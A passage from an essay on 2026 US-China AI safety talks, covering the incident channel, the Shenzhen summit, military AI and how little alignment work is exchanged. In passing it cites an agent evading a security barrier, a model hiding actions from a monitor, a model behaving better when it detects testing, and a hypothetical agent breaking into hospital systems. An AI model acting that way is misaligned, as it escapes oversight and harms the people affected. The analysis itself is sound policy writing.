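Official contact resumed in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. That is an easier subject for rivals than alignment, because each government can guard its own models without explaining how it trains them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

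The first session took place in the United States in September, during trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

This arrangement adds AI to trade talks that the two governments already hold, which reached their eighth round in September. It also makes officials who mainly handle tariffs responsible for AI safety, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt that work.

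Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

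The word "superintelligence" mostly reflects Trump's taste, since the White House uses it for ordinary AI too. It could still cause confusion in a technical agreement, because countries would have nothing to report through an incident channel limited to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

Besides the spread of dangerous knowledge, Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is the closest the American side came to alignment, although he meant protocols for responding to such agents, not methods for preventing them.

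玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, described the agenda in more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reported that time had been short in September and that negotiators would take up specifics in November. It suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also proposed giving other countries a voice.

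A shared definition of serious loss of control would help alignment researchers as well as diplomats. To write one, the two sides would have to compare cases, such as an agent that gets around a security barrier to finish its task or a model that hides its actions from a monitor. Each side could start with public incidents and would not need to describe how it trains its models.

### What was said before Shenzhen

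Two American secretaries described the talks differently on 10 November. In a New York speech, Bessent predicted that the two sides would exchange testing practices and discuss how to keep human judgement in command. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned against illusions about their differences.

After a G7 meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the US and China had held technical-level conversations about AI but that he had nothing to announce. He said each side had heard the other's perspective and the matter was "still a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

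The two statements are compatible, because Bessent was describing what he expected and Rubio what had happened. Together, they suggest that by then the governments had exchanged views about AI safety but not testing practices. Bessent also did not say in his speech how detailed the exchange would be. American officials could hand over a checklist that any developer might find online, which would be little help to China's testers, or they could share something more useful, such as how they discovered that a model was behaving better because it had detected that it was being tested.

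### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were friendly in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Washington had announced its new chip rule three days earlier.

Accounts differ on what the two leaders agreed about AI. Some outlets ran headlines saying they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump told NBC only that both men favoured such guardrails but had not defined them, which means they had not yet agreed to any particular one.

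In the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump spoke in favour of cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

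If both governments accept it, this agreement would cover much more than the 2024 nuclear statement, because armed forces use AI for far more than nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" military action, and a commander choosing targets from an AI-generated list might count as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. The agreement would not require either side to share anything, and keeping a human in the loop does not ensure that a military AI is well aligned.

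| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both sides agreed to use | "AI" in official texts |
| Next round, as announced in September | By November | In November |
| Safeguards discussed in Shenzhen | At least "minimum guardrails", undefined | Coordination against safety risks; no mechanism named |
| Military use | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI in general should always stay under human control |
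| Rules for all countries | Trump opposes global regulation | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The two countries differ most deeply over global regulation. At the summit Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, although he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. In Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. Hinton's proposal does not depend on settling this dispute, because two countries can exchange methods without any global rule. In that respect it suits Trump's position better than most ideas for international cooperation on AI. However, Trump has not said that he wants to exchange alignment research.

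### The November session

In September, Bessent said senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen, according to Phoenix TV. Shortly before the summit, United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were working out the attendees and agenda.

It is unclear whether that session took place. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relying on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Lower-ranking officials may have met quietly, and the Geneva talks of 2024 also produced little public information. But a government that had exchanged testing practices, as Bessent had promised, would have had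 some reason to say so.

Relations did not break down after the new chip limits. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, on 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for several minerals that the United States needs, although its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the chip rules violated the leaders' understandings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a failure to renew the truce could end both.

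### How much of this is alignment work

| What changes hands | Main examples | Do the US and China both take part? | Alignment content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Red lines, company commitments, the nuclear statement | Yes | Goals, but no methods |
| Assessments | *International AI Safety Report* | Scientists from both; the US government did not back the 2026 edition | A summary of published methods |
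| Test methods | The network's joint exercises | Only the US | Ways of measuring behaviour |
| Incident warnings | The channel announced in September 2026 | Both agreed; its status is unclear | Possibly reports of misbehaving agents |
| Alignment research | Joint academic papers, research priorities | Yes, through scientists | Methods and findings, nearly all public |

Neither government has announced that it has sent the other an alignment method. Researchers exchange methods through universities and open publication, which predate Hinton's proposal and don't depend on it. The network Hinton imagines, in which institutes develop and share such methods, does not exist between the two countries. The institutes that do work together compare tests and leave most research on training to companies and universities.

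### Whether small channels lead to larger ones

Many people who follow the talks expect small agreements to make larger ones possible. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September, but they valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might build trust by starting with something fairly easy, such as farm trade. He put AI among the harder subjects.

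An incident channel might lead to further cooperation because it could bring engineers from the two countries into contact. If an AI agent built in one country broke into a hospital's computer systems in the other, the officials handling the alert would need engineers to explain what it had done and how to stop it. Once those engineers knew one another, they could discuss why such agents misbehave and which remedies had failed. This fits Ding's finding that specialists in nuclear technology pass on complicated safety knowledge only after working together. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also sees a hotline as a step in the right direction, for the more modest reason that it could help the governments tell an accident from an attack.

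Chinese scientists also see room for more cooperation, even though they reject American calls for a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two sides to put the incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on definitions and on what each must report. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and co-wrote the 2023 alignment survey, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. That position is close to the red lines from Beijing and to the speed limit that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants for AI that improves itself. The disagreement in Hong Kong was much more about slowing AI in general than about which systems are dangerous.

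Others think the two governments are already close to the limit of what they can agree on. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump is willing to allow talks partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a Chinese model that overtook the American ones could end the talks just when each side had most to learn from the other. Bessent has said that keeping this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That view leaves little room for helping China make its models safer.

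The record since 2024 supports the more doubtful view so far. After the Geneva talks, the two governments took six months to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and almost two more years to announce a channel. In the weeks after the announcement, they did not publicly define any incident that would require using it. None of this work threatened anyone's lead in AI, so sharing alignment methods with some commercial value would presumably take longer.

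But the crisis line was only about ten weeks old in early December, and governments rarely publish the details of such a line while still negotiating them. Cooperation between the nuclear laboratories also seemed unlikely until shortly before it began. A joint definition of loss of control would be better evidence of progress than another friendly summit, because officials would have to ask their engineers what had gone wrong in order to write it.
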